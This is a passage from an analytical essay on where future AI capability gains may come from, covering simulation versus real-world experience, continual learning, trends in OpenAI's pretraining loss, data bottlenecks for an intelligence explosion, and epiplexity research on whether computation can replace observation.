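The example may prove less than Javed wants. Engineers who know how sound bounces off walls could simulate that and let a virtual drone discover echolocation by trial and error, without knowing how to solve the navigation problem themselves. Sutton's objection would still apply, because their simulation would leave things out. "The world is infinitely complex," he told Sequoia, "and any simulation of it is microscopic." His examples of what simulations miss include the friction and wear in a robot's motors and what is going on in another person's mind.

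Huang then raised the best counterexample in the conversation. As she understood it, many of the newer self-driving car companies trained their systems mainly in simulation, then adjusted them for real roads, and this worked very well. Javed didn't deny it, but he asked how many engineers it had taken, and whether the only problems worth solving are those for which a company can hire a large team to build a simulator. He was sure the engineers had built a simulator, found that it didn't match the road, and fixed it, several times over. In his view, the engineers were learning from the world, and the agent could do that instead. Sutton added that something unexpected will happen anyway once the car is on the road.

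If simulation works wherever people put enough effort into it, as this answer suggests, the objection is mainly about the human labour required, which would fall if AI systems could build and repair the simulators. Javed comes close to saying this himself. He thinks agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves", because an agent that keeps learning can correct its own model as soon as a prediction fails. Whether a person or a program makes the corrections, they still have to be based on what happens on real roads.

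### Learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, bases a separate argument on how the laboratories spend their money. He points to the supply chain of companies that build training environments, in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, without rehearsing every piece of software they might ever need. If they won't, then artificial general intelligence, which he defines as something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, isn't imminent.

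Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for this because image classification is a textbook problem. Patel thinks the reply missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the biologist will have a different small task the next day. Building a custom training pipeline for each task isn't worth the money. A human employee is valuable because they can learn each one from a few corrections by a colleague.

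Patel thinks robotics shows the same gap. A person with very little practice can do useful work by operating an existing robot remotely, so the hardware is already good enough. Companies have to record people folding laundry in a thousand homes because their learning algorithms are much worse than a person's.

Some people reply that the laboratories only need to build an automated AI researcher, and millions of copies of it will then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that the laboratories are teaching models to make PowerPoint slides, which isn't necessary for automating AI research, so they don't seem to be counting on this plan. One reader replied in a comment on the essay that the automated researchers would only have to speed up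 ordinary research, doing 5 to 15 years of work in one to three, and wouldn't need any special insight.

Another reply is that it's more efficient to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy relearn it for every customer. Patel agrees about common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on knowledge specific to one company.

The same reader had a better answer, which was that a large group of AI agents could identify a skill it lacked, collect data from tens of thousands of copies of the model at work, build a training environment and update the model. The model might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn the job sooner. This would also answer Javed's question about the engineers on holiday. The reader admits that it wouldn't work for everything. For example, a model couldn't learn how to win a war this way,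 because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

Patel's evidence is indirect. A laboratory might teach Excel because customers will pay for it this year, even if it expects a much better learner in three years. The spending suggests that in late 2025 the laboratories didn't expect such a learner within months, but it is weak evidence of what they expected in the longer term. Patel expected them to release something called continual learning during 2026, and thought that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

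Patel's argument also supports a narrower conclusion than Silver and Sutton's. The biologist already knows what a macrophage looks like on her slides, so a model that learned this from her would not discover anything new. It would only need to learn from far fewer examples. Better sample efficiency could fully solve the problem Patel raises without answering Silver and Sutton's question about where new knowledge would come from.

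### Two companies and the place of simulation

Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton regards current deep learning methods as "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas.

The main obstacle to continual learning is *catastrophic forgetting*. Updating a whole model on one new example damages what it already knew. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines the design behind the company, in which every weight has its own step size, meaning how much it changes after each example, and the system learns these step sizes. Most weights would hardly change, so old knowledge would survive. Sutton would combine this with an algorithm called continual backprop. Ordinary training starts with random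 weights and gradually loses their variety, while continual backprop keeps adding new random units, and training determines which are useful.

Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with current technology, since just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton estimates that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives about a hundredfold gain in ten years, so the target is plausible if 2,000 watts would be enough today. Javed thinks the right algorithms could use less than 2,000 watts even now. He also says that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, and that results would almost certainly get worse before they got better, so he thinks the big laboratories won't try.

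Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round ever. By September it had added six "cofounders", four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It has published nothing that would let outsiders judge its progress. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result since the company's training cluster started up in June.

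Ineffable Intelligence's investors have described its method in general terms. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write that the company will use no pretraining and no human data, only an agent learning from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". NVIDIA, which is designing the computing infrastructure with the company, describes models that "learn through simulation and experience".

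Silver therefore seems to be planning what Sutton warns against, because any world that people can build is a small one by Sutton's argument. Their joint essay doesn't settle the matter. Silver and Sutton observe that agents that mastered simulated games never progressed to the open-ended problems of real life, but a few pages earlier they count measurements from a materials simulator as a grounded reward.

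The two also treat human knowledge differently. Silver's company is starting without any. Sutton says prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed is happy for developers to pretrain as much as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards.

Silver's best evidence comes from Go. When DeepMind removed human games from its Go program's training, the program's Elo rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000, according to Huang and Lin. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player should win about one game in 1,800. But Go can be simulated exactly. StarCraft can too, yet DeepMind's StarCraft program, which three of the new cofounders worked on, still needed human matches for training.

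For some purposes, such as mathematics, the small world may not matter. An agent might also use an inaccurate simulator to learn how to learn, by practising exploration and recovering from mistakes, and then learn the facts in the real world. Sutton and Javed could not easily object, because they argue that an agent that keeps learning can repair a faulty model. How much real experience the repair would take is an open question, and Ineffable hasn't said when or how its agents would leave the simulation.

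The plan is least convincing for discovering how nature works. Huang and Lin ask readers to imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. But in a simulator built on Newton's laws, Mercury would always follow the orbit those laws predict, so the machine couldn't learn from it that Mercury's real orbit is different.

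## The case that existing data still has more to give

In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found Mercury's departure from Newton's laws through a better analysis of existing records of the planet's position, which went back more than 150 years. Some researchers think AI developers are in a similar situation. They expect much future progress to come from models that learn more from data the developers already hold, with search and experience in supporting roles.

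Most of this case rests on OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text, and on an argument that AI could find a far better way of learning through work done entirely inside the data centre. Both date from late 2026.

### What OpenAI's loss figures measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. The loss, or log-perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems.

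Their losses imply that these models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Small differences per token compound over a passage. A loss of 0.76 is 0.15 per token lower than a loss of 0.91, so over 100 tokens the better model gives the correct text a probability about three million times higher (e^15).

Pachocki thinks of pretraining as compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in less space, because it only has to record what it didn't predict. At a loss of 0.99 each token takes about 1.43 bits, and at 0.76 about 1.10. Spelling and grammar are fairly easy to learn, but to save more space the model has to learn deeper regularities. For example, if a worked calculation ends with "the total is", the only reliable way to predict the next number is to do the sum.

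On this account, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and developers then draw them out by prompting, further training on examples, or reinforcement learning. Pachocki's example is GPT-4, which could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI noticed this and deliberately trained for it, which led to the modern reasoning model. If he is right, a verifier mostly helps draw out abilities the model already has, and the search route depends on developers continuing to improve the pretrained base model.

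He expects more new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. Nobody has been able to predict which ability will appear at which loss, so loss is better for tracking progress than for forecasting a model's abilities.

### A steep fall after a flat stretch

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures a few days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, leaving out one model that the company used only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

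Most of the earlier fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and after that the loss hardly changed. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog thezvi that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years before. The much larger GPT-4.5 did better, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025, during this flat stretch, that progress from imitation was slowing. A shortage of chips at OpenAI could help explain the stretch, which makes it weak evidence that models had learned most of what text could teach them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025) reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 computing operations to continue the growth of earlier GPT models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed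 them to serve customers and run experiments. Reinforcement learning could improve a model with less computation, and GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor.

The steep fall may then reflect a backlog of research taking effect at once. On LessWrong, gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its problems with large pretraining runs, applied two years of ordinary improvements and used the computing power it had built up in the meantime. Pachocki gives a similar explanation, crediting mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation of research only in smaller part.

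Because of the backlog, the sevenfold acceleration is a poor guide to the next few years. Averaged over the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4's release, the fall of 0.15 is about 0.04 a year, twice the earlier rate. Even this doubling is evidence against the idea that pretraining had reached its limit in 2025.

### Whether the improvement is real

OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of that choice. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they could get better at predicting code without becoming more capable in general. Pachocki concedes that for GPT-2 and GPT-3, the ability to predict code is a poor guide to other abilities.

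Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested the point on 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only material from after the models' training cutoffs. The three measurements agreed closely, and his main results were much the same whichever he used. This weakens Ord's objection, though OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more sharply than those models' developers did.

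OpenAI also changed its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 1.01. An uncorrected change like this could hide some of the progress made during the flat stretch. It can't explain the steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

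Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokenizer, and got a loss of 0.819, well below GPT-4's and close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company would be unlikely to get so close if OpenAI's models had improved only through greater exposure to OpenAI's code.

The low end of the scale is harder to interpret. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as the name of a variable, and no model can predict it perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero. Nobody knows how high that floor is. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near it, even as each small reduction in loss brings a larger jump in ability. If he is right, a second flat stretch would also be ambiguous.

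### How much of the progress came from pretraining

Models improved quickly while OpenAI's loss stayed flat. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, started growing 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The figures for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

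| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Better pretraining helped as well. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o without o3's training in reasoning.

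Pachocki could accept every number in the table. He acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. In his view, o3's abilities were latent in a base model about as good as GPT-4o's. A critic would say that reinforcement learning added them. Scores would rise at the same loss under either account, so these figures aren't evidence for one over the other.

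Ivanov estimated how much progress happens without any improvement in the base model by predicting each model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower base-model loss. He cautions that the leading companies' private models may behave differently.

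The mathematics results are better evidence for Pachocki's view. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to the base model with a loss of 0.76. But the models were also improving in many other ways over the same period, and Mowshowitz reasonably asks how much of the jump the lower loss caused.

### Old data or new

A falling loss doesn't by itself show that models are learning more from the same data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on many combinations of the public methods and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better datasets cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

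Much of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. The 2019 dataset held only about nine billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the datasets drew on the whole web, and developers trained separate programs to pick out the text that would help a model most. This supports the view that developers could get more out of the existing web, but this kind of progress can run out, since they can only filter a fixed collection so well. Patel and Han add that the gains from filtering may be smaller for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also credit better model designs with making very large training runs possible, a benefit their measurements leave out.

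They did not test synthetic data, though they assume the big laboratories use a lot of it. This matters for interpreting OpenAI's steep fall. If OpenAI found a way to learn more from the same text, the fall directly supports the third view. If it trained on model-written programs that had passed their tests, search deserves some of the credit. Training on records of customers working with coding tools would be a form of learning from the world. Pachocki's "research and compute" could cover any of these.

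Size alone probably isn't the explanation, at least at Anthropic. Kaplan disclosed that most of the models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the old trend.

### Three ways to run short

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks further ahead. Its author considers a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and, with little growth in the number of chips, each round of discoveries speeds up the next. A common objection is that such rapid progress would run out of data. The author divides possible shortages into three kinds:

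- *Quantity* is more of what a developer already has, such as more programming exercises of the same difficulty.
- *Quality* is the same skills done better, such as an expert's step-by-step solution in place of a student's.
- *Coverage* is skills that the data leaves out. A developer may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no recording of anyone building one.

The author worries least about the quantity of data. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same text in any number of experiments.

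Quality is harder to improve because of what the author calls the human-quality ceiling. So far developers have improved their data by bringing it closer to the best human work. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from, and a start-up called Mechanize turns real software into training environments. Once AI is better than the experts, it can no longer improve by copying them. It would instead have to think for a long time to produce demonstrations better than any it had seen, or invent problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The author thinks this will work but will be slower than copying.

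The author calls the coverage problem a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs as well as from the original paper. If an AI system invents a replacement, none of that material will exist for the new design. The system could write a paper and add it to the next model's training data, but current models learn little from a single paper. AI might therefore fall behind human researchers on the methods it invented, even if it matches them on the methods it inherited. It could overcome this problem by generating a large and varied set of examples, or by becoming a better learner.

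The author thinks neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. For example, three successive advances that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if each took 50% longer, so each would still take half as long as the one before.

This depends on the handicap staying constant. If each advance made good data twice as hard to produce, the three steps would take 18 months each and progress would not accelerate. That could happen if checking superhuman work becomes harder as the work improves. The author suggests the handicap is small, because data in many areas has already been approaching the human ceiling and software progress may not have slowed there.

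### Learning as efficiently as a person

The most ambitious part of the plan is for AI researchers inside a data centre to discover a learning algorithm as sample-efficient as a human. Developers would then need only as much data for each job as a person needs to learn it.

Estimates of how much less efficiently models learn than people depend on what one counts. Llama 3 was trained on 75,000 times as much text as a keen reader takes in. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks how teenagers learn to drive "10,000x faster than Waymo", the self-driving car company. Both comparisons overstate the human advantage, because Llama learned far more facts than any one reader knows, and a teenager has watched things move for 16 years before the first driving lesson. But even if correcting for this made each gap a hundred times smaller, people would still learn at least a hundred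 times more efficiently.

People show that much better learning is physically possible. The author of the Forethought essay sees several ways to get there:

- Researchers could improve the training algorithms themselves.
- Models already learn much more efficiently from material in front of them than from training, and this ability could grow, especially if they could store their own thoughts in a richer form than words.
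- They could generate extra practice from a few real examples.
- If current methods reach a limit, a great many AI researchers could search for entirely new ones.

### From the data centre to the workplace

An algorithm developed on digital tasks might also work in a hospital or a factory, because learning algorithms generalise much better than the networks they train. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method produced networks that mastered both. The Transformer was first used for text and then spread to images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet people can use it to learn string theory.

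These examples show that a learning method can work in a new field, but the plan also needs it to stay efficient there. The Transformer works for robots, but they still need far more examples than a person does. AlphaZero's method transferred only between games with exact rules. Efficiency may transfer less well than the method itself because a learner can learn from few examples only by making assumptions, and those assumptions suit some subjects better than others. An algorithm developed on code might assume that the same action always has the same result, as it does in a program running in isolation, but patients can respond differently to the same treatment.

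The human example is the most impressive one, but it went in the other direction, from the physical world to abstract subjects. People also invented writing and mathematics and shaped them into something human brains could learn, whereas nobody has adapted physical things like wheat fields to suit an AI.

The author's better argument is that AI companies, unlike evolution, could test for transfer. They could develop algorithms on programming and mathematics, try them on accounting software, online games, government computer systems and a few real-world jobs, and keep whichever transferred best. This would catch many bad assumptions early, but the algorithm would no longer come from the data centre alone, and progress would depend partly on how quickly the real-world tests gave results. Some transfer seems likely, but it is much less certain that the first efficient algorithm will need no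 more real data than a person does.

The author estimates that collecting the data would take months. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience per job. That could be plenty for bookkeeping. But no single recording would be longer than four months, however many people took part, so the recordings might miss the harvest on a farm, or the effect of this year's teaching on next year's exam results.

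Some knowledge is specific to a single role, and AI would have to learn it by shadowing the one person who has it. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. The author expects many of them to accept exclusive deals in which an AI trained on their data works only for them. The author also guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

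The essay's title is bolder than its conclusions. The author thinks a lack of data might significantly delay AI matching human researchers, because skills learned through reinforcement learning still don't carry over well to other tasks. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most research tasks. The plan also needs language models' training to become as sample-efficient as human learning, but the author is unsure whether it has become much more sample-efficient over time. And some improvements work only with more computation, so a shortage of chips could block the explosion even if a lack of data did not.

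### Where the three views part

The three views overlap in practice. Sutton and Javed don't object to pretraining, Pachocki's company uses reinforcement learning heavily, and the last step of Forethought's plan has people wearing cameras at work. The main disagreement is over whether computation can replace observing the world. Silver is relying on simulation, which Sutton distrusts.

Pachocki and the supporters of search disagree about how much a model can learn from having its answers checked. If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, a laboratory that stops improving its base models will soon get little from more search. If reinforcement learning can build new abilities, a model with a verifier and enough chips could develop abilities well beyond those it learned from its training text.

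Wei expects AI to solve any task that is solvable and easy to verify, but this will change the economy much less if most valuable work is hard to verify.

The remaining disagreement is about how long it takes to learn what we need from the world. If four months of recordings are enough to learn most jobs, gathering experience is a short final stage after the computing is done. But if the important answers require a growing season or a clinical trial, the time needed to collect them will limit progress however good the learning algorithm is.

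## Whether computation can stand in for observation

A standard result in information theory, the *data processing inequality*, seems to rule out learning anything new by computation alone. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that someone has collected about it, and Y anything they work out from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If a blood test carries 0.3 bits of information about whether a patient has a disease, no analysis of the result can extract 0.4.

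*Kolmogorov complexity* leads to a similar conclusion without using probabilities. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant, because one way to print f(x) is to print x and run f on it. A billion digits of pi look complicated, but a few lines of code can print them, so by this measure they contain almost no information.

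AlphaZero doesn't seem to fit. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, and AlphaZero's training program is also short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains hardly any information. But it has tens of millions of parameters, and it plays far better than anyone who has only read the rules.

### Information for a learner with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to a hidden assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would not need AlphaZero, because a short program could check every possible continuation of a game and always choose the best move. No real computer could finish that search, so a network that already plays well is much more useful to a real player than the rules it was trained from.

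*From Entropy to Epiplexity* splits the information in a dataset into two parts. *Time-bounded entropy* is the part that still looks random to an observer with a given amount of computing time. *Epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure the observer can learn.

Suppose someone wants to send a dataset in as few bits as possible. They can send a program that predicts the data, followed by the corrections the receiver needs where its predictions are wrong. A longer program makes the whole message shorter if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds. Epiplexity is the length of the program in the shortest such message, and time-bounded entropy is the expected length of the corrections in that message.

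Formally, let X be the data and T the time limit, and consider only programs P that can sample from a probability distribution over possible datasets, and calculate any dataset's probability, within that limit. Let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is an average over the datasets that could have turned up. Then

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

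time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

A million alternating 0s and 1s have very little entropy or epiplexity. A million coin tosses have about a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict them better than guessing. A shelf of novels has a lot of both, because grammar and common knowledge go into the program and the novelists' less predictable choices go into the corrections.

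Both quantities depend on the time limit. A *pseudorandom generator* is a short program that stretches a secret seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that look like coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that observer the output has only 256 bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy for an observer with realistic limits. So a deterministic program can create information for a limited observer, although in this case the information is all noise.

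Nobody can search through every program, so in practice the researchers train neural networks. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level:

Σ (loss on each token when the model first meets it − the finished model's loss on that token)

The area is small if the loss drops at once, because there was little to learn, or if the loss never drops. It is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time. A more rigorous method usually gives figures several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

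### Making structure by running a rule

A clean test uses *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next value based only on the current values of that cell and its two neighbours. The 256 possible rules are all equally short to write down. Finzi and colleagues ran three of them for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

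| Rule | What it produces | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating patterns | Drops quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparent noise | Doesn't drop | High | Low |
| 54 | A mixture of order and disorder | Keeps dropping slowly | Medium | High |

The three datasets came from nearly identical programs and took the same computation to produce, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Computation alone therefore doesn't guarantee good training data. The output also has to contain patterns that the learner can find with effort.

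In rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide. A model without enough compute to simulate every step has to learn how these patterns behave. In a second experiment, with 64 steps, some models could write out intermediate rows before answering. Above a certain amount of compute, these models suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Learning the patterns had been a shortcut for models that couldn't do this, much as what AlphaZero learned about chess is a shortcut because it can't search the whole game.

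Even the order of the data can matter. In classical information theory, a list of chess moves and the final position give the same amount of information in either order. The researchers trained models of up to 160 million parameters on five billion tokens of chess games in each order. A model that saw the moves first could get the position by following the rules, but one that saw the position first had to work out which moves might have led to it. The position-first order was harder to predict, and models learned more structure from it, though only with enough computation.

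They then trained models from both groups on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The models that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. On chess puzzles, the two groups did equally well.

The puzzle result fits Finzi and colleagues' own warning about epiplexity. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whatever that structure is about, so a model can learn a lot that doesn't help with a particular task.

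### Whether computed structure is useful elsewhere

Later experiments have tested how well epiplexity predicts usefulness. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on each of five collections of text and code. Models trained on data with higher epiplexity did better on a range of other tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but it rested on very few data points and was only borderline significant. Choosing training data by epiplexity raised a larger model's average score from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best rival method.

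They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text from a second copy of GPT-2 that they had rewarded for producing high-epiplexity data. The first copy's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7, but training on text from an unrewarded copy also raised it to 76.0. When both models started from random weights, the method gave no gain. The improvement seems to have depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from human text.

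A bolder idea is to begin a language model's training on patterns that have nothing to do with language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated patterns on 12×12 grids of cells with ten possible values, each grid updated by its own small random neural network. Models that trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns before moving to text reached up to 6% lower *perplexity*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 6% drop is a fall of about 0.06 in the loss.

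Seven months later, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced most of the effect, with a drop of 5.4%. The gap closed when they changed the scale of the random numbers that the models' token representations start from, because this helped the models trained only on text more than the others. Dividing a fixed amount of computing between patterns and text never beat using all of it on text, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text and the model had to train on them repeatedly. Adding the patterns on top of normal training helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not models that had a billion.

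Human text is therefore very hard to replace with arbitrary computed patterns. These results are much weaker evidence about verified proofs or working programs, which are closer to what developers want models to produce. Stern and colleagues also found that models forgot the patterns once training moved on to text, and they attribute this to the separate first stage of training rather than to synthetic data in general.

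Language models that write their own problems run into a related difficulty. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems in which one model proposes tasks, attempts them and checks the answers. Many of these systems stop improving, or get worse, after a few rounds. In one, the model drifted towards setting trivial problems whose output was the same as the input. The paper argues that, for improvement to continue, each round has to contain more for the model to learn than the last, the model's capacity has to grow to absorb it, and a closed loop will eventually need information from outside.

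That last point is right about facts missing from the model's training data. It is less convincing for mathematics and board games, where the rules determine the answers. AlphaZero, for example, needed no outside data to learn board games. A closed loop may well have a limit in such subjects, but nobody has shown that the limit is close.

### A number's factors and a coin's bias

The number 8,051 has only one set of prime factors, so someone who wants to find them needs no further data. Dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5 and so on) finds them on the 23rd attempt: 8,051 = 83 × 97. For a 600-digit number, the same method might have to try divisors up to about 10^300, which no computer could do. The factors are still fully determined by the number, so a better method could make it possible to find them without new data.

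A coin's bias is a different kind of unknown. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p. After n tosses, the 95% margin of error on an estimate of p is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The worst case is p = 0.5. Getting the margin down to 0.01 then takes

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600 tosses

and getting it down to 0.001 takes 100 times as many. A data centre needs just as many tosses as a pocket calculator.

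Fewer tosses can be enough, but only with other information. Someone who knows that the coin came from an ordinary mint can be fairly sure that p is near 0.5 before the first toss. Someone else might measure the coin and find that it is bent. Simulating more tosses doesn't help, because the simulator needs a value of p to start with.

Drug trials face the same problem. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If a chemist could predict the damage from the drug's structure, the trial might be smaller, but that prediction would rest on earlier observations of other drugs.

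Epiplexity doesn't remove this limit. If W is the coin's bias and X is the record of tosses, no calculation on X can yield more information about the bias than their mutual information, I(X; W). Computation can help a learner with limited computing power use more of the information already in the data. For example, an encrypted laboratory result is useless to a doctor until someone decrypts it, although the encrypted file and its key together contain everything the doctor wants to know. But raising the limit takes new observations.

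### How much a few observations could reveal

Computation may be able to extract much more from a few observations than people assume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, argued this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second. Over about seven weeks, people record 4,194,304 bits. They work out that the bits form a grid, and some think it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and from these people infer most of the physics of the world shown in them.

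Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of making full use of what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But repeated halving narrows them quickly. If a complete statement of a physical theory takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, there are at most 2^8,000 theories of exactly that length, so 8,000 perfectly informative bits would be enough to pick out the right one. A single webcam image can contain millions of bits.

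But most of those bits are not informative about physics. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out in a 2023 reply that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on shows no more than a cheap camera would. A few frames of a falling apple suggest that it falls with constant acceleration, and the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing. A hypothesis that predicts the picture also needs bits to describe the apple, the camera and the lighting.

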